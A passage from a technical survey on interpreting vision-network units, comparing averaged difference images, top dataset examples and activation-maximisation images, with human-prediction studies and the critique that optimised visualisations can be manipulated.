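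Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the test to 767 units in nine networks and collected over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80% for every network. For two networks, they then made the task harder by taking the new photographs from slightly less extreme positions in the ranking, such as the 99th percentile, while keeping the same references. Accuracy fell sharply even at this first step, and with optimised references it fell almost to chance. People had learned to recognise extreme images, but could predict the unit's response to milder ones much less well.

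A difference image made from the top and bottom 1% of a dataset includes many of these milder images, so it might describe a unit's ordinary behaviour better than nine extreme examples do. It might instead just be blurrier, and these experiments can't show which is true.

### How much the inhibiting images contribute

After the first experiment, a few of Borowski's participants said they had worked by elimination, choosing one new photograph because the other clearly resembled the inhibiting references. The researchers designed the second experiment partly to follow this up. Adding inhibiting images tended to raise accuracy, and so did showing nine images of each kind instead of one. The rise from 73% to 91% combines both changes, so it overstates the effect of the inhibiting images.

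Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured the elimination effect directly in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They kept the inhibiting references but replaced the activating ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking, around number 25,000 of 50,000, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants chose correctly in 60.0% of 2,480 trials for the classifier ResNet-50 and 53.6% of 1,840 trials for the classifier ViT-B/32, compared with 83% and 80% when they saw the full set of references. By the guessing formula, they knew the answer in about 20% and 7% of trials, compared with 66% and 60% with the full set.

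Colin and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the test, since someone who knows only that a unit is not a corn detector can still pass. The same result modestly supports subtracting an inhibiting average, because it shows that inhibiting images carry some information. But elimination works in this test only because the wrong answer always comes from the inhibiting extreme. Most images that fail to activate a unit are far from that extreme and may look nothing like the inhibiting set.

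In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026) tested 50 units from a network's last layer. For each unit, they took the 48 photographs that activated it most and the 48 that activated it least, out of a million. Participants saw 24 photographs from one end and had to match them with one of two other groups of 24, one from each end. Accuracy was 96% for a network trained with labels on a million photographs, 87% for one trained without labels on 10,000, and 68% for an untrained network. Each network had 35 to 38 participants after exclusions.

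These scores do not prove that the lowest-ranked photographs have anything in common. If the highest-ranked ones all show dogs and the lowest-ranked ones are a random mixture, a participant can still match one random mixture with another. In the network trained without labels, each unit is a principal component, whose sign is arbitrary, so the choice of which end to call inhibiting is arbitrary too.

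The 68% for the untrained network shows that people could often tell apart the groups of photographs produced by random weights alone. This is another reason to compare difference images with those from an untrained network.

### Guessing what inhibits a unit

In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) asked whether people can work out what inhibits a feature after seeing what activates it. They define a maximally exciting image as any input that gives the feature a large value, and a maximally inhibiting image as one that gives it a large negative value. A maximally tense image excites and inhibits the feature at the same time. They count either a single unit or a weighted combination of units in a layer as a feature, and their human experiment used combinations found by a clustering algorithm.

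They recruited 48 people online and tested 15 features in each of three layers of InceptionV1 (the first convolutional layer, a middle one and a late one). In each trial, a participant saw six crops from photographs, the second to seventh most activating in a set of 50,000 images. Next to them were nine candidates: the most activating crop, the most inhibiting one and seven distractors. The distractors had moderate values for the feature but strongly activated its layer as a whole, so that they would contain salient objects rather than empty background. The participant first picked the activating crop, then picked the inhibiting one from the remaining eight, and saw the correct answers after every trial.

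Participants identified the activating crop well in all three layers. They identified the inhibiting crop significantly better in the first layer than in the other two (p ≈ 0.00001). People could learn what the opposite of a feature looks like in the first layer, but not easily in the deeper layers.

Linearity explains the first-layer result. Apart from the bias, reversing an image's contrast reverses a first-layer unit's weighted sum, so the inhibiting crops look roughly like the activating ones with their colours reversed. For example, where orange above black activates a feature, black above orange inhibits it. If the whole dataset is symmetric in this way, the inhibiting average lies as far from the overall mean as the activating average, in the opposite direction, and

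D = mA − mI = 2 × (mA − mall).

The subtraction then doubles the contrast and improves the ratio of signal to sampling error by a factor of about 1.4, but it adds no information. In deeper layers this symmetry does not hold, so the average inhibiting image can show something a reader could not have guessed from the average activating image.

The experiment does not establish that inhibiting images in deep layers are meaningless. If dogs activate a unit and cars inhibit it, nobody could guess the cars from the dogs, but seeing several cars would still be informative. Participants never saw a set of inhibiting examples for the feature they were judging. They also had only one inhibiting crop to find for each feature, so a single odd photograph could make a feature look unpredictable.

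### Why the most inhibiting images can mislead

Hamblin and colleagues also argue that strongly inhibiting images will often be uninformative. ReLU outputs zero for any negative pre-activation, so making it more negative doesn't change the unit's output. Negative weights are useful when they cancel excitation that would otherwise activate the unit by mistake. Their example is a banana detector that must not activate for a duck's bill, which is also yellow and curved.

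Suppose the unit has no bias, the positive contributions to its pre-activation add up to E⁺, and the absolute values of the negative contributions add up to E⁻.

| Photograph | E⁺ | E⁻ | Pre-activation | Activation | Activation without negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Duck's bill | 8 | 9 | −1 | 0 | 8 |
| Car | 0 | 12 | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The car ranks lowest, so it enters the inhibiting set, although the unit would not respond to cars even without its negative weights. Those weights matter most for the photograph of the duck's bill, but it falls in the middle of the ranking, which the recipe usually leaves out. Training has little direct effect on how low the car ranks, because a ReLU unit passes on no gradient when its output is zero. The car's value of −12 may just be a by-product of what the unit learned from other images.

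The duck's bill is a tense image, because both E⁺ and E⁻ are large. To find such images in a real network, Hamblin and colleagues multiply each activation in an earlier layer by the gradient of the unit's value with respect to that activation, then add up the positive and negative products separately. They tested this on the output classes of several networks. The products from most layers added up to nearly the unit's actual value, but those from the pixels did not. The method therefore requires access to the network's internals, unlike a difference image.

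They tried it on a well-known curve detector in InceptionV1. Curves in one orientation activate this unit and curves in the opposite orientation inhibit it, so here the most inhibiting images do show a feature that inhibits the unit. Plain patches of colour neither activate nor inhibit it. Some tense images contain an activating curve in one place and an inhibiting curve in another. In others, both effects come from the same place and are harder to interpret.

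A tense image in a deep layer may reflect only how the network stores its features. A network can represent more features than it has units by letting features share units, an arrangement called superposition. One feature may then excite an unrelated unit, and negative weights have to cancel the interference. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of six numbers. With 12 hidden units, each number affected only its own output. With fewer hidden units, numbers also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs. In the deeper layers of InceptionV1, the same photographs often appeared tense for many of the 20 units sampled, whereas the most activating photographs differed from unit to unit.

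### What a blue region can mean

A blue region in a difference image may show a feature that the unit detects and opposes, as it probably would for the curve detector. It may also show only what some unrelated low-ranking images have in common, like the car in the example. The picture does not distinguish between these, and the blue may not come from the inhibiting images at all. The difference image can be written as

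D = (mA − mall) − (mI − mall).

Suppose a pixel's average brightness in the whole dataset is 0.4. If it averages 0.4 in the activating set and 0.7 in the inhibiting set, D is −0.3 because the inhibiting images are unusually bright there. If it averages 0.1 in the activating set and 0.4 in the inhibiting set, D is also −0.3, but because the activating images are unusually dark there. An analyst can tell these cases apart by displaying the two bracketed terms as separate pictures.

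Another check is whether the inhibiting set is specific to the unit. Hamblin and colleagues divide the number of different images across all the units' sets by the combined size of those sets. For 20 units with 600 MNIST digits each, this ratio would be 0.05 if every unit had the same set and about 0.91 if the sets were random. If the ratio is much lower for the inhibiting sets than for the activating sets, many units share their lowest-ranking digits, and similar blue regions in their pictures give little information about any one unit.

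For photographs, software can also help judge whether an inhibiting set has a common theme. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes one measure of how clear a common theme a set of examples has, and another of whether the set contains several unrelated themes. It also compares such measures with human judgements. If an inhibiting set scores no higher for clarity than a random set of photographs, an analyst has little reason to interpret the blue regions as an opposed feature.

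Biological neurons show that a unit's negative side can be meaningful. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports that many neurons in the visual cortex of macaques and mice fire more for one set of features and less for a distinct second set, with firing rates varying gradually between the two extremes. A ReLU unit cannot signal further inhibition once its output is zero, so the finding applies more naturally to tanh units.

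### Finding the part that matters

A difference image assigns a colour to every position, so it should help people predict which part of an image affects a unit. Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people could make this prediction in 2021, using separate images rather than a difference image. They showed participants the same strongly activating photograph twice, with a plain square covering a different part each time, and asked which version would activate the unit more. The references were nine activating images, with no inhibiting ones. Each of the five conditions had 50 online participants, and the test covered 18 units.

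Participants were right 60% of the time without references and 66% to 68% with them, whether the references were photographs, optimised images or a mixture. Choosing the version that left the main object visible gave the right answer 63% of the time. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only one to six percentage points higher than the other participants. Recognising what the images that most activate a unit have in common is evidently much easier than knowing which part of a photograph activates it. The experiment cannot show whether inhibiting references would have helped.

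*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a similar test with 174 participants and three networks, in which participants predicted better with a newer kind of optimised image than with the older kind. In *VITAL* (2025), 58 participants made several judgements, including how well optimised images matched photographs that strongly activated the same unit. Both studies mainly compare ways of optimising images, so they don't settle whether inhibiting images help.

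Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with tasks that participants could not solve by ruling out an option. Participants saw nine activating photographs of a feature, heat maps of where it was active in them, and an optimised image. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph, or described the feature in words. The researchers analysed responses from 377 people on six vision models. On a scale where 50 is chance, the models' median scores for clicking ranged from 71 to 86.

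Features that were active in a small area were easier to understand than those spread across the image. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Participants were most confident when describing the features of the model DINOv2, but they did worst on those features in the clicking task, and their descriptions of them agreed least. Someone who finds a difference image easy to interpret may also be wrong about the unit.

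Other recent tests include less extreme images or rely less on people. A study for *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) began with 21 participants. Participants looked at five activating photographs, then rated how active a feature would be in each part of ten others, half of them chosen at random. The task took 25 minutes on average for only two features. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that a better choice of inputs to show human raters cut the cost of labelling by a factor of about 30. Colin and colleagues describe a 2024 method that replaces participants with a computed measure of visual similarity. Its scores correlate with human results.

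### A direct test of averaged pictures

An experimenter could adapt these designs to difference images with little difficulty. The participants would see two digits from the MNIST test set and choose the one with the higher pre-activation for a given hidden unit. Separate groups would see different material:

- no picture
- the activating average alone
- the activating and inhibiting averages side by side
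- the difference image
- nine activating and nine inhibiting digits
- the difference image of another unit

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the utility of an explanation as the accuracy of people's predictions with it minus their accuracy without it. By this measure, the inhibiting images are useful if people predict the unit more accurately with the difference image, or with the two averages side by side, than with the activating average alone. If the difference image does no better than the two averages side by side, the subtraction adds only convenience. The group shown another unit's picture would show how much people gain from general hints, such as that most units tend to respond to more ink.

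The choice of digits matters as much as the choice of pictures. Some pairs should come from the extremes of the ranking and others from nearer the middle, where accuracy may fall sharply, as it did for photographs. Some should show the same digit, such as two 4s, so that participants can't succeed just by knowing which digits activate the unit. Others should show one digit twice with different strokes erased, to test whether the colours mark the parts that affect the unit. Repeating the experiment with CIFAR-10 would show how much the method depends on centred images.

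Each group needs about 1,250 independent responses to detect a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75% with 80% power. Responses to the same unit are not independent, so each group would need more than that. The 2023 design of 84 units with 30 responses each gives 2,520 responses per group and would be a reasonable start.

Researchers should also run the test by computer, taking the dot product of the difference image with each digit image and choosing the digit image with the higher result. If the computer scores clearly higher than the participants, the difference image contains information that people fail to see. If both score poorly when the two digit images show the same digit, the difference image probably shows little beyond which digits the unit prefers.

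## How the averages compare with optimised images

The main alternative to averaging is activation maximisation, which builds an image by repeatedly changing its pixels to raise a unit's value. Erhan and colleagues introduced it in the 2009 study in which they also averaged generated digits, so they could compare both kinds of picture for the same units. The pictures often differed, and for a first-layer unit the reason follows from simple algebra.

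### Climbing the gradient

Let h(x) be a unit's pre-activation for an image x. The optimised image is

x* = arg max h(x), over all images x with ‖x‖ = ρ.

Here ‖x‖ is the length of the image (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values), and ρ is a fixed number. Without such a limit many units would have no best image, because raising the contrast would raise the weighted sum for ever. Erhan and colleagues set ρ to the average length of the images in the dataset and searched as follows:

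1. Fill an image with random pixel values between 0 and 1.
2. Run it through the network and compute the gradient of h.
3. Move the image a small step along the gradient: x ← x + η∇h(x), where η is the step size.
4. Rescale the image to length ρ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the pre-activation hardly rises any more.

This is the same kind of calculation that trains a network, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. It may stop at a local maximum, an image that no small change improves but that is not the best overall. Erhan and colleagues therefore ran it from nine random starting points for each unit and kept the image with the highest value. They let pixels go below 0 and above 1 because keeping them within that range gave worse pictures.

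Erhan and colleagues trained deep belief networks and stacked denoising autoencoders (which learn to restore corrupted images) without labels on 2.5 million artificially deformed MNIST digits. Most of the nine starting points for the optimisation led to roughly the same picture, even for third-layer units, and to similar activations. They found this surprising because nothing guarantees that a unit's activation has a single peak in such a network. They report similar behaviour after training with labels. Feucht and Bau describe the MNIST pictures as lines and curves for early units and entire digits for late ones, whereas Erhan and colleagues say only that some third-layer pictures look like "pseudo-digits".

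Erhan and colleagues also fed each optimised image back into the network and found that it mostly activated the unit it was optimised for and not the others. But in their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues note that an image optimised for the "hartebeest" output unit is likely to also strongly activate the unit for "impala", a similar-looking antelope.

For second-layer units in the deep belief network, the optimised images were sharper than the digit-like averages of generated samples and looked more like parts of digits. Erhan and colleagues suggest that the optimised images may be more accurate, since each sample also contains whatever the other units contribute. A difference image has the same problem, because a digit that activates a unit also contains strokes that the unit ignores. However, they had no objective measure for comparing the pictures. When they moved from 12-by-12 to 20-by-20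 patches of photographs, different starting points no longer led to the same optimised image, so variety in the images makes both methods less reliable.

### Why two pictures of one unit can disagree

For a first-layer unit, h(x) = w·x + b. The dot product equals ‖w‖ × ρ × cos θ, where θ is the angle between the image and the weights, and it is largest when that angle is zero. So

x* = ρ × w/‖w‖.

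The optimised image is the weight image rescaled, whereas the difference image for Gaussian images is proportional to Sw. For the earlier unit with weights (1, −0.5) and a pixel correlation of 0.8, the optimised image of length one is (0.89, −0.45), and the difference image rescaled to length one is (0.89, 0.45). They differ only in the sign of the second pixel. The optimised image gives a higher weighted sum, 1.12 compared with 0.67, but it combines a bright pixel with a dark one, which is rare in this dataset.

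The two methods would agree if the optimisation were limited to equally probable images. Let d be an image's deviation from the mean image. If images are Gaussian, those with the same value of dᵀS⁻¹d are equally probable, and the one with the highest pre-activation has d proportional to Sw, the direction of the difference image. Equivalently, the most probable image that produces a given pre-activation deviates from the mean in this direction. In the two-pixel example, an image that raises the pre-activation three standard deviations above its mean is about 18 times as probable if d lies along Sw as if it lies along w.

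In deeper layers, the gradient at the finished optimised image points in the same direction as the image. If it didn't, a small change to the image that kept its length constant would still raise the unit's value. The optimised image therefore shows the gradient's direction at one extreme point, while the activation-weighted average reflects the gradient averaged over the whole dataset and multiplied by S.

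Optimisation works better than averaging for some units whose averages cancel. If a unit computes the absolute value of w·x, its difference image is blank for symmetric data, but optimisation reaches either w or −w, depending on where it starts. The chance that nine random starts all reach the same one is 1 in 256.

For the earlier four-pixel unit, activated by 1100 and 0011, the best image depends on the limit used in the search. All the images in the unit's dataset have length √2. If the search keeps to that length, the best images are 1100 and 0011, each with an activation of 1. If it only keeps every pixel between 0 and 1, the best image is 1111, with an activation of 2. That image isn't in the dataset, and a reader would conclude from it that the unit responds only to brightness.

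### Why the search produces speckle

On photograph classifiers, the plain search usually fails. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) report in *Feature Visualization* that it fills the image with meaningless high-frequency patterns, fine detail that alternates from pixel to pixel. Such images can activate a unit more strongly than any photograph. In one example from the 2019 survey, a network classified an unrecognisable pattern as a bell pepper.

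Part of the reason is that many tiny changes add up. Suppose a first-layer unit for MNIST has weights of 0.1 on the 50 pixels of a stroke and random weights of +0.1 or −0.1 on the other 734. Painting the full stroke raises the pre-activation by 5. Changing each of the other pixels by only 0.07, in the direction of its weight's sign, raises it by 5.1, so optimising the image does not favour the stroke.

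Olah and colleagues point to another cause in the design of convolutional networks. Pooling layers and convolutions that skip positions make the gradient larger at some pixels than at their neighbours, which produces a checkerboard. Olah and colleagues add that nobody fully understands why the patterns form, and that these seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer.

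Averages of real images contain little of this speckle because the images themselves contain little. But a difference image therefore can't reveal that a unit responds strongly to speckle.

### Penalties, transformations and a changed basis

One remedy is to subtract a penalty R(x) from the unit's value and maximise the result. A common penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image slightly after every step has a similar effect. Both weaken real edges, although a filter that blurs only within smooth regions preserves them better.

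For a first-layer unit and Gaussian images, the penalty (λ/2) × dᵀS⁻¹d produces the optimised image d = Sw/λ, which again has the shape of the difference image. This penalty is heaviest on the patterns with the least variance, which in photographs are the finest ones. Penalising high frequencies roughly approximates this penalty, so it should move an optimised image away from w and towards Sw. Some of the natural look of modern optimised images therefore comes from assumptions about photographs rather than from the unit.

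With random transformations, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image a little before each step, so only patterns that still activate the unit afterwards can build up. A checkerboard that alternates from pixel to pixel reverses its sign when it moves by one pixel, so the pattern tends to lose in one position what it gained in the previous one.

The strongest remedy is a learned prior. In Nguyen and colleagues' version, a generator network turns 4,096 numbers into a realistic image, and the search changes those numbers instead of the pixels. The results are the most photorealistic, but Olah and colleagues point out that it may be unclear what came from the unit and what came from the generator. Averages have a similar problem, because even a unit with random weights gives a digit-like picture on MNIST.

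Olah and colleagues' own contribution was to change the coordinates in which the search takes its steps. They describe the image as a sum of waves of different frequencies (a Fourier basis) and scale the waves so that all frequencies have equal energy. They also remove the correlations between colours. The same images remain possible and the maxima stay where they were, but the steps point in a different direction. To see which direction, write d = Mu, where u holds the new coordinates and M is a matrix chosen so that MMᵀ = S. For a first-layer unit, the gradient with respect to u is Mᵀw, so a plain gradient step changes the image by a multiple of

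M(Mᵀw) = Sw.

Each step therefore moves the image in the direction of the difference image instead of the weights. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether their change of basis only speeds up the search or also affects where it ends. By this calculation, the image should look more like Sw if the search stops early, and more like w if the search runs to the end with the image's length fixed. The match is only approximate because Olah and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each coordinate.

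The Fourier basis removes correlations only if they are the same everywhere in the image. That is roughly true of photographs but not of MNIST, where pixels in the centre vary between images while those in the corners are always the same. For digits, scaled principal components would be a better choice.

The settings Olah and colleagues used also need changing for small images. They took 2,560 steps at a learning rate of 0.05. Before each step they padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped the padding. A shift of 16 pixels would push a 28-pixel digit more than halfway out of the frame.

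*TensorFlow Tutorial #13-B* (Pedersen, 2016) provides code for activation maximisation on a small MNIST classifier. The network has two convolutional layers, with 16 and 36 filters, and a fully connected layer of 128 units. It reaches about 99% accuracy. Pedersen chose it because the images from a large photograph classifier were "just complex wavy patterns". The network would also be convenient for making both difference images and optimised images of the same units.

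### Negative images and diverse images

Optimisation can also show what inhibits a unit, by changing the image to lower the unit's activation instead of raising it. Olah and colleagues mention this only briefly, as a way to get one very negative example. In the first layer, the negative image is the positive one with its contrast reversed, but in deeper layers it can show something the positive image doesn't. The optimisation must use the pre-activation, because a ReLU unit with an activation of zero has no gradient to follow.

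A negative image can also carry almost no information about its unit. The unit that computes the absolute value of w·x has a minimum of zero, which it reaches for every image at right angles to w. The search would remove the w component from the random starting image and stop, leaving noise unrelated to the unit. Making several negative images from different starts reveals the problem, because the images will have nothing in common.

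A single positive image can mislead too, if a unit responds to several kinds of input. Olah and colleagues' remedy is to optimise several images at once and reward them for being different. For each image a, they compute a matrix Gₐ from the layer's filter maps. Its entry for filters i and j is the product of the two filters' values at each position, added up over all positions. This records which filters are active together, regardless of where. The diversity term is

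C = −Σ (Gₐ · G_b)/(‖Gₐ‖ × ‖G_b‖), summed over all pairs of different images a and b,

where each matrix is treated as one long list of numbers. The search maximises C together with the unit's value.

For one unit in GoogLeNet, a photograph classifier, a single optimised image had eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit responded to the top of a dog's head. When several images were optimised together with a term that rewards diversity, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so fur texture was a better description. Dataset examples broadly confirmed this, and included a spoon with a fur-like texture and colour. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. However, the diversity term can also add unrelated details, such as eyes, or make the images differ in unnatural ways.

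### Starting the search from averages

Multifaceted feature visualisation, the 2016 method in which Nguyen and colleagues grouped a unit's top images, combines averaging and optimisation. The full algorithm, for their AlexNet-style network, works as follows:

1. Collect images that activate the unit. For an output unit these are the roughly 1,300 training images of its class, and for a hidden unit its top 1,000 images or crops.
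2. Record a layer's activations for each image. For an output unit this is the layer just below it, with 4,096 units. For a hidden unit it is the unit's own layer, and in a convolutional layer only the values at one position.
3. Reduce each list of activations to 50 numbers using principal components.
4. Place the images on a two-dimensional map using t-SNE, a method that puts similar items close together.
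5. Divide the map into ten clusters using k-means, which assigns each image to the nearest of ten centres.
6. Average the 15 images nearest to each centre.
7. Start activation maximisation from each average instead of from noise, with a total-variation penalty and random shifts.

Averages of 15 images worked better than single images or averages of 50, 100 or 200. The number of clusters, ten, was chosen by hand, and the right number is still unknown.

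Optimising images for the bell pepper output unit produced separate pictures of red, yellow and green peppers, alone and in groups. For the grocery store unit, it produced rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. The colours were more natural than in earlier optimised images, and fragments of objects were less often scattered across the picture.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest two reasons why the averages help the search. An average may supply the general layout of colours, which the search then fills in, or it may contain faint copies of the original images, one of which the search recovers. To investigate, they started the search from blends of two photographs from different clusters. It usually produced one type of image rather than a mixture, but it often changed details such as the number of ostriches. This suggests that the average guides the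 general scene more than the specific objects.

For research on averages, the features that the search drops are the most useful part of its results. When the search started from stuffed peppers, it produced whole peppers without stuffing. The unit may ignore stuffing, or whole peppers may be much easier for the search to reach. An average alone would give no reason to suspect that the unit ignores stuffing, because it shows whatever the images have in common, whether or not the unit responds to it.

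Bells, human faces and trucks also activated the hidden sixth-layer unit that responded to turtles and scuba divers. The averages for its clusters differ greatly, yet every search ended in a similar picture, resembling a turtle with goggles. Another method, which highlights the parts of an image responsible for a unit's activation, found a circular, goggle-like pattern in four different images. The unit may therefore respond to one shape that occurs in many objects, although the cluster averages make it look polysemantic. Nguyen and colleagues do not consider this settled, because the search could also end at the unit's strongest feature from every starting point, even if the unit has others.

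### The reliability critique

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues question whether optimised images explain how networks process real ones. They call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant images, and they built networks in which this happens.

Their first construction, a fooling circuit, uses a small extra classifier that outputs e = 1 for a photograph and e = 0 for an optimised image, including the noisy stages of the search. Let f be the activation of a unit for feathers and g that of a unit for doughnuts, and let k be a number at least as large as either can get. The new unit computes

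A = ReLU(g − k × e) + ReLU(f + k × e − k).

The first term is zero for a photograph and the second equals f, so the unit responds to feathers. An optimised image makes the second term zero and the first equal to g, so the search produces a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues applied this method to the whole last layer of InceptionV1 and could make the optimised images show anything, including the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

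Their second construction needs no classifier, because optimised images usually activate units far more strongly than photographs do. They added units with biases so negative that optimised images activate them but no photograph does. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then had nearly identical optimised images, with no change in accuracy.

These constructions require someone to tamper with the network, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary InceptionV1. For each of ten random classes, they made ten optimised images for the class's output unit. At every layer, they measured how well the activations for these images correlated with those for photographs of the same class. They rescaled the results so that two photographs of the same class score 1 on average and two of different classes score 0. In the first two thirds of the layers, the optimised images scored close to 0,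 about the same as photographs of a different class. The scores rose only in the last third.

Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since a drawing of a cat doesn't need the texture of a photograph. But the low scores continued into layers thought to detect parts of objects. The images' unfamiliarity to the network doesn't explain the low scores by itself, because photographs from a dataset that shares no classes with the network still resembled others of their own class much more closely. The test covered only output units of one network and one way of making optimised images.

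The third part of the critique is a theorem. Suppose a person knows which images give a unit its highest and lowest values, and knows those values. If they guess the midpoint for every other image, they are never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no strategy can guarantee a smaller maximum error for neural networks in general, because for any strategy there is a unit with the same two extremes for which some prediction is wrong by at least half the range.

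Two different units can share the same maximising and minimising images, even when each is a weighted sum of two pixels. If pixels must lie between 0 and 1, the units x₁ and 1 − x₂ both reach their maximum of 1 at the image (1, 0) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 1), but at (1, 1) the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. Limiting the length of the image vector instead of the pixel values would distinguish the units, because each optimised image would then be proportional to its unit's weights.

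The theorem concerns the worst case, so some units may still be predictable in practice. People do predict units better than chance from optimised images, though less accurately than from photographs. Across 84 units, Geirhos and colleagues found that people tended to predict a unit more accurately when its gradient turned less in the first steps of the search (correlation −0.36). A first-layer weighted sum is the limiting case, since its gradient never turns.

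### Which objections apply to averages

A fooling circuit doesn't change a difference image made from photographs, because its unit ranks photographs exactly as the feather unit does, apart from rare mistakes by the circuit's classifier. The extra units in the second construction don't change the image either, since they output zero for photographs. To change a difference image, someone has to change the unit's values on real images.

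Geirhos and colleagues point out that the second construction could replace a unit's top examples if the extra units became active for, say, the top 5% of images. Averaging offers some protection against smaller changes. An attack that replaces nine of the 600 images in an MNIST activating set shifts each pixel of the average by at most 0.015, though it could replace every picture in a display of the top nine. But an attack that alters the top 5% of images could replace the entire activating set if that set is the top 1%.

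Geirhos and colleagues note that top examples pass their empirical test by definition, because they are real images. The images used to make a difference image pass for the same reason, but the difference image itself is not a natural image and may have negative pixel values. This doesn't matter if the difference image only summarises two sets of images. Anyone who claims that the difference image itself activates the unit should add it to the mean image, run the result through the network and compare the activations layer by layer.

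The theoretical objection applies in full to difference images, because a difference image depends only on which images are in the two sets. If two units have the same images in their top and bottom 10% but rank the other 80% in opposite orders, their difference images are identical. Averages use more than two images, which sometimes helps. For example, they distinguish the unit x₁ from the unit 1 − x₂ as long as the dataset has enough images in which both pixels are bright or both are dark.

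Accidental correlations in the dataset affect averages much more than optimised images. If every cow stands on grass, a unit that responds only to grass may have a cow-like shape in its average. Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation separates what causes a unit's response from what only accompanies the cause. Optimisation without a learned prior has this advantage because it changes a pixel only to raise the unit's value. A strong learned prior weakens the advantage, because a generator trained on images where cows always stand on grass may add the cow. Geirhos and colleagues warn that such a picture would pass their test.

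### Optimisation in 2025

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, apply the same optimisation procedure to three convolutional classifiers and a vision transformer. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and combines information between them. They optimise each image in a Fourier basis for 1,000 steps, with random shifts, rotations and changes of scale. For the transformer's hidden layers, they maximise one channel's values over all patches together.

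In MobileNet, the smallest of the networks, they found edges and fine textures in early layers, honeycombs and spirals in the middle, and fur, eyes and flower-like shapes in later layers. The transformer's output units gave more diffuse pictures without clear boundaries. They described the pictures by eye, so this is weaker evidence than a test like that of Geirhos and colleagues.

As written, Zhu and Cangelosi's algorithm does not scale the frequencies, so its Fourier basis does not explain the suppression of high-frequency noise that they attribute to it. An unscaled Fourier basis only rotates the coordinates, so plain gradient ascent takes the same steps as it would on pixels, apart from an overall step size. If the algorithm does suppress noise, the cause is either the random transformations or a scaling that the written version omits.

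A 2023 method, Magnitude Constrained Optimization, fixes the strength of each frequency at its level in natural images and optimises only the phases, which determine where the waves line up. For a first-layer unit, the result takes its phases from the weights and its strengths from the photographs. In the two-pixel example this gives (1, 0.5), apart from scale. This happens to be proportional to the difference image, and the second pixel again has the opposite sign to its weight. Making an optimised image look more natural can therefore make it a less faithful picture of the weights.

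Zhu and Cangelosi object that combining many strongly activating images does not guarantee a coherent summary of a unit. That is true of a unit activated by cats, foxes and cars. However, they do not test averages, and their objection is weaker for aligned digits.

### Choosing between the methods

Which method takes less compute depends on how many units an analyst wants to see. Passing the 60,000 MNIST training images through a network once gives the values needed for every unit's difference image. Optimising an image for a single unit over 2,560 steps takes 2,560 forward passes and 2,560 backward passes. If a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, this is equivalent to 7,680 forward passes. Optimisation then takes less compute than averaging for up to seven units, but about 16 times as much for 128 units. Using several starts per unit multiplies the compute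 for optimisation by the number of starts.

| | Difference image | Top examples | Optimised image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Hundreds of images in each set, preferably aligned | A large collection to search, but only a few images to show | None for the plain search; a learned prior needs training images |
| Access to gradients | No | No | Yes |
| Cost | One forward pass per image, shared by all units | The same | Hundreds or thousands of forward and backward passes per unit |
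| Several facets | Blends or cancels them unless the analyst clusters the images first | Shows them separately, but nine images may all come from one facet | Usually shows one; several starts, a diversity term or cluster averages can reveal more |
| Claim to causation | Weak: shows what varies with the unit's value in the dataset | Weak: does not show which part of an image matters | Stronger: the search changes pixels to raise the unit's value, though perhaps in ways that do not occur in real images |
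| Typical failure | A blank or blurred picture, or a wrong sign caused by correlated pixels | A reader mistakes the background or a frequent companion for the feature | Speckle, or a realistic picture whose details come from the prior |

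## Checks against the network's weights and behaviour

In a small network, an analyst can compare a difference image with the weights and see what happens when a unit or part of an image changes. These checks assume that a single unit is worth picturing. If a layer stores its information in combinations of units, as it may, a picture of one unit would show an arbitrary part of that information.

### Single units and random directions

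In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested this on a convolutional network for MNIST. They wrote a layer's activations for an image x as a list of numbers, φ(x). Ranking images by one unit's activation means ranking them by φ(x)·e, where e has a 1 in that unit's place and zeros elsewhere. They replaced e with a list of random numbers, v, so that each image's score was a random weighted sum of all the units' activations, and looked at the test images with the highest scores.

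The images that most activated random mixtures of units looked as coherent as those that most activated single units. One unit's top images were all 0s, 5s and 6s, which Szegedy and colleagues described as sharing a round lower stroke. The top images for one random mixture were almost all 5s. The result was the same for photographs in AlexNet, and they concluded that the meaningful information lies more in the layer as a whole than in its individual units.

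However, they judged a few rows of images by eye, and a random direction can easily pass that test. The last layers of a good digit classifier give images of the same digit similar activations, so the images form about ten clusters. For any direction, the top images tend to come from the one or two clusters furthest along it.

Averages have the same weakness. For any layer and any images,

Cov(x, φ(x)·v) = Σ vᵢ × Cov(x, φᵢ(x)).

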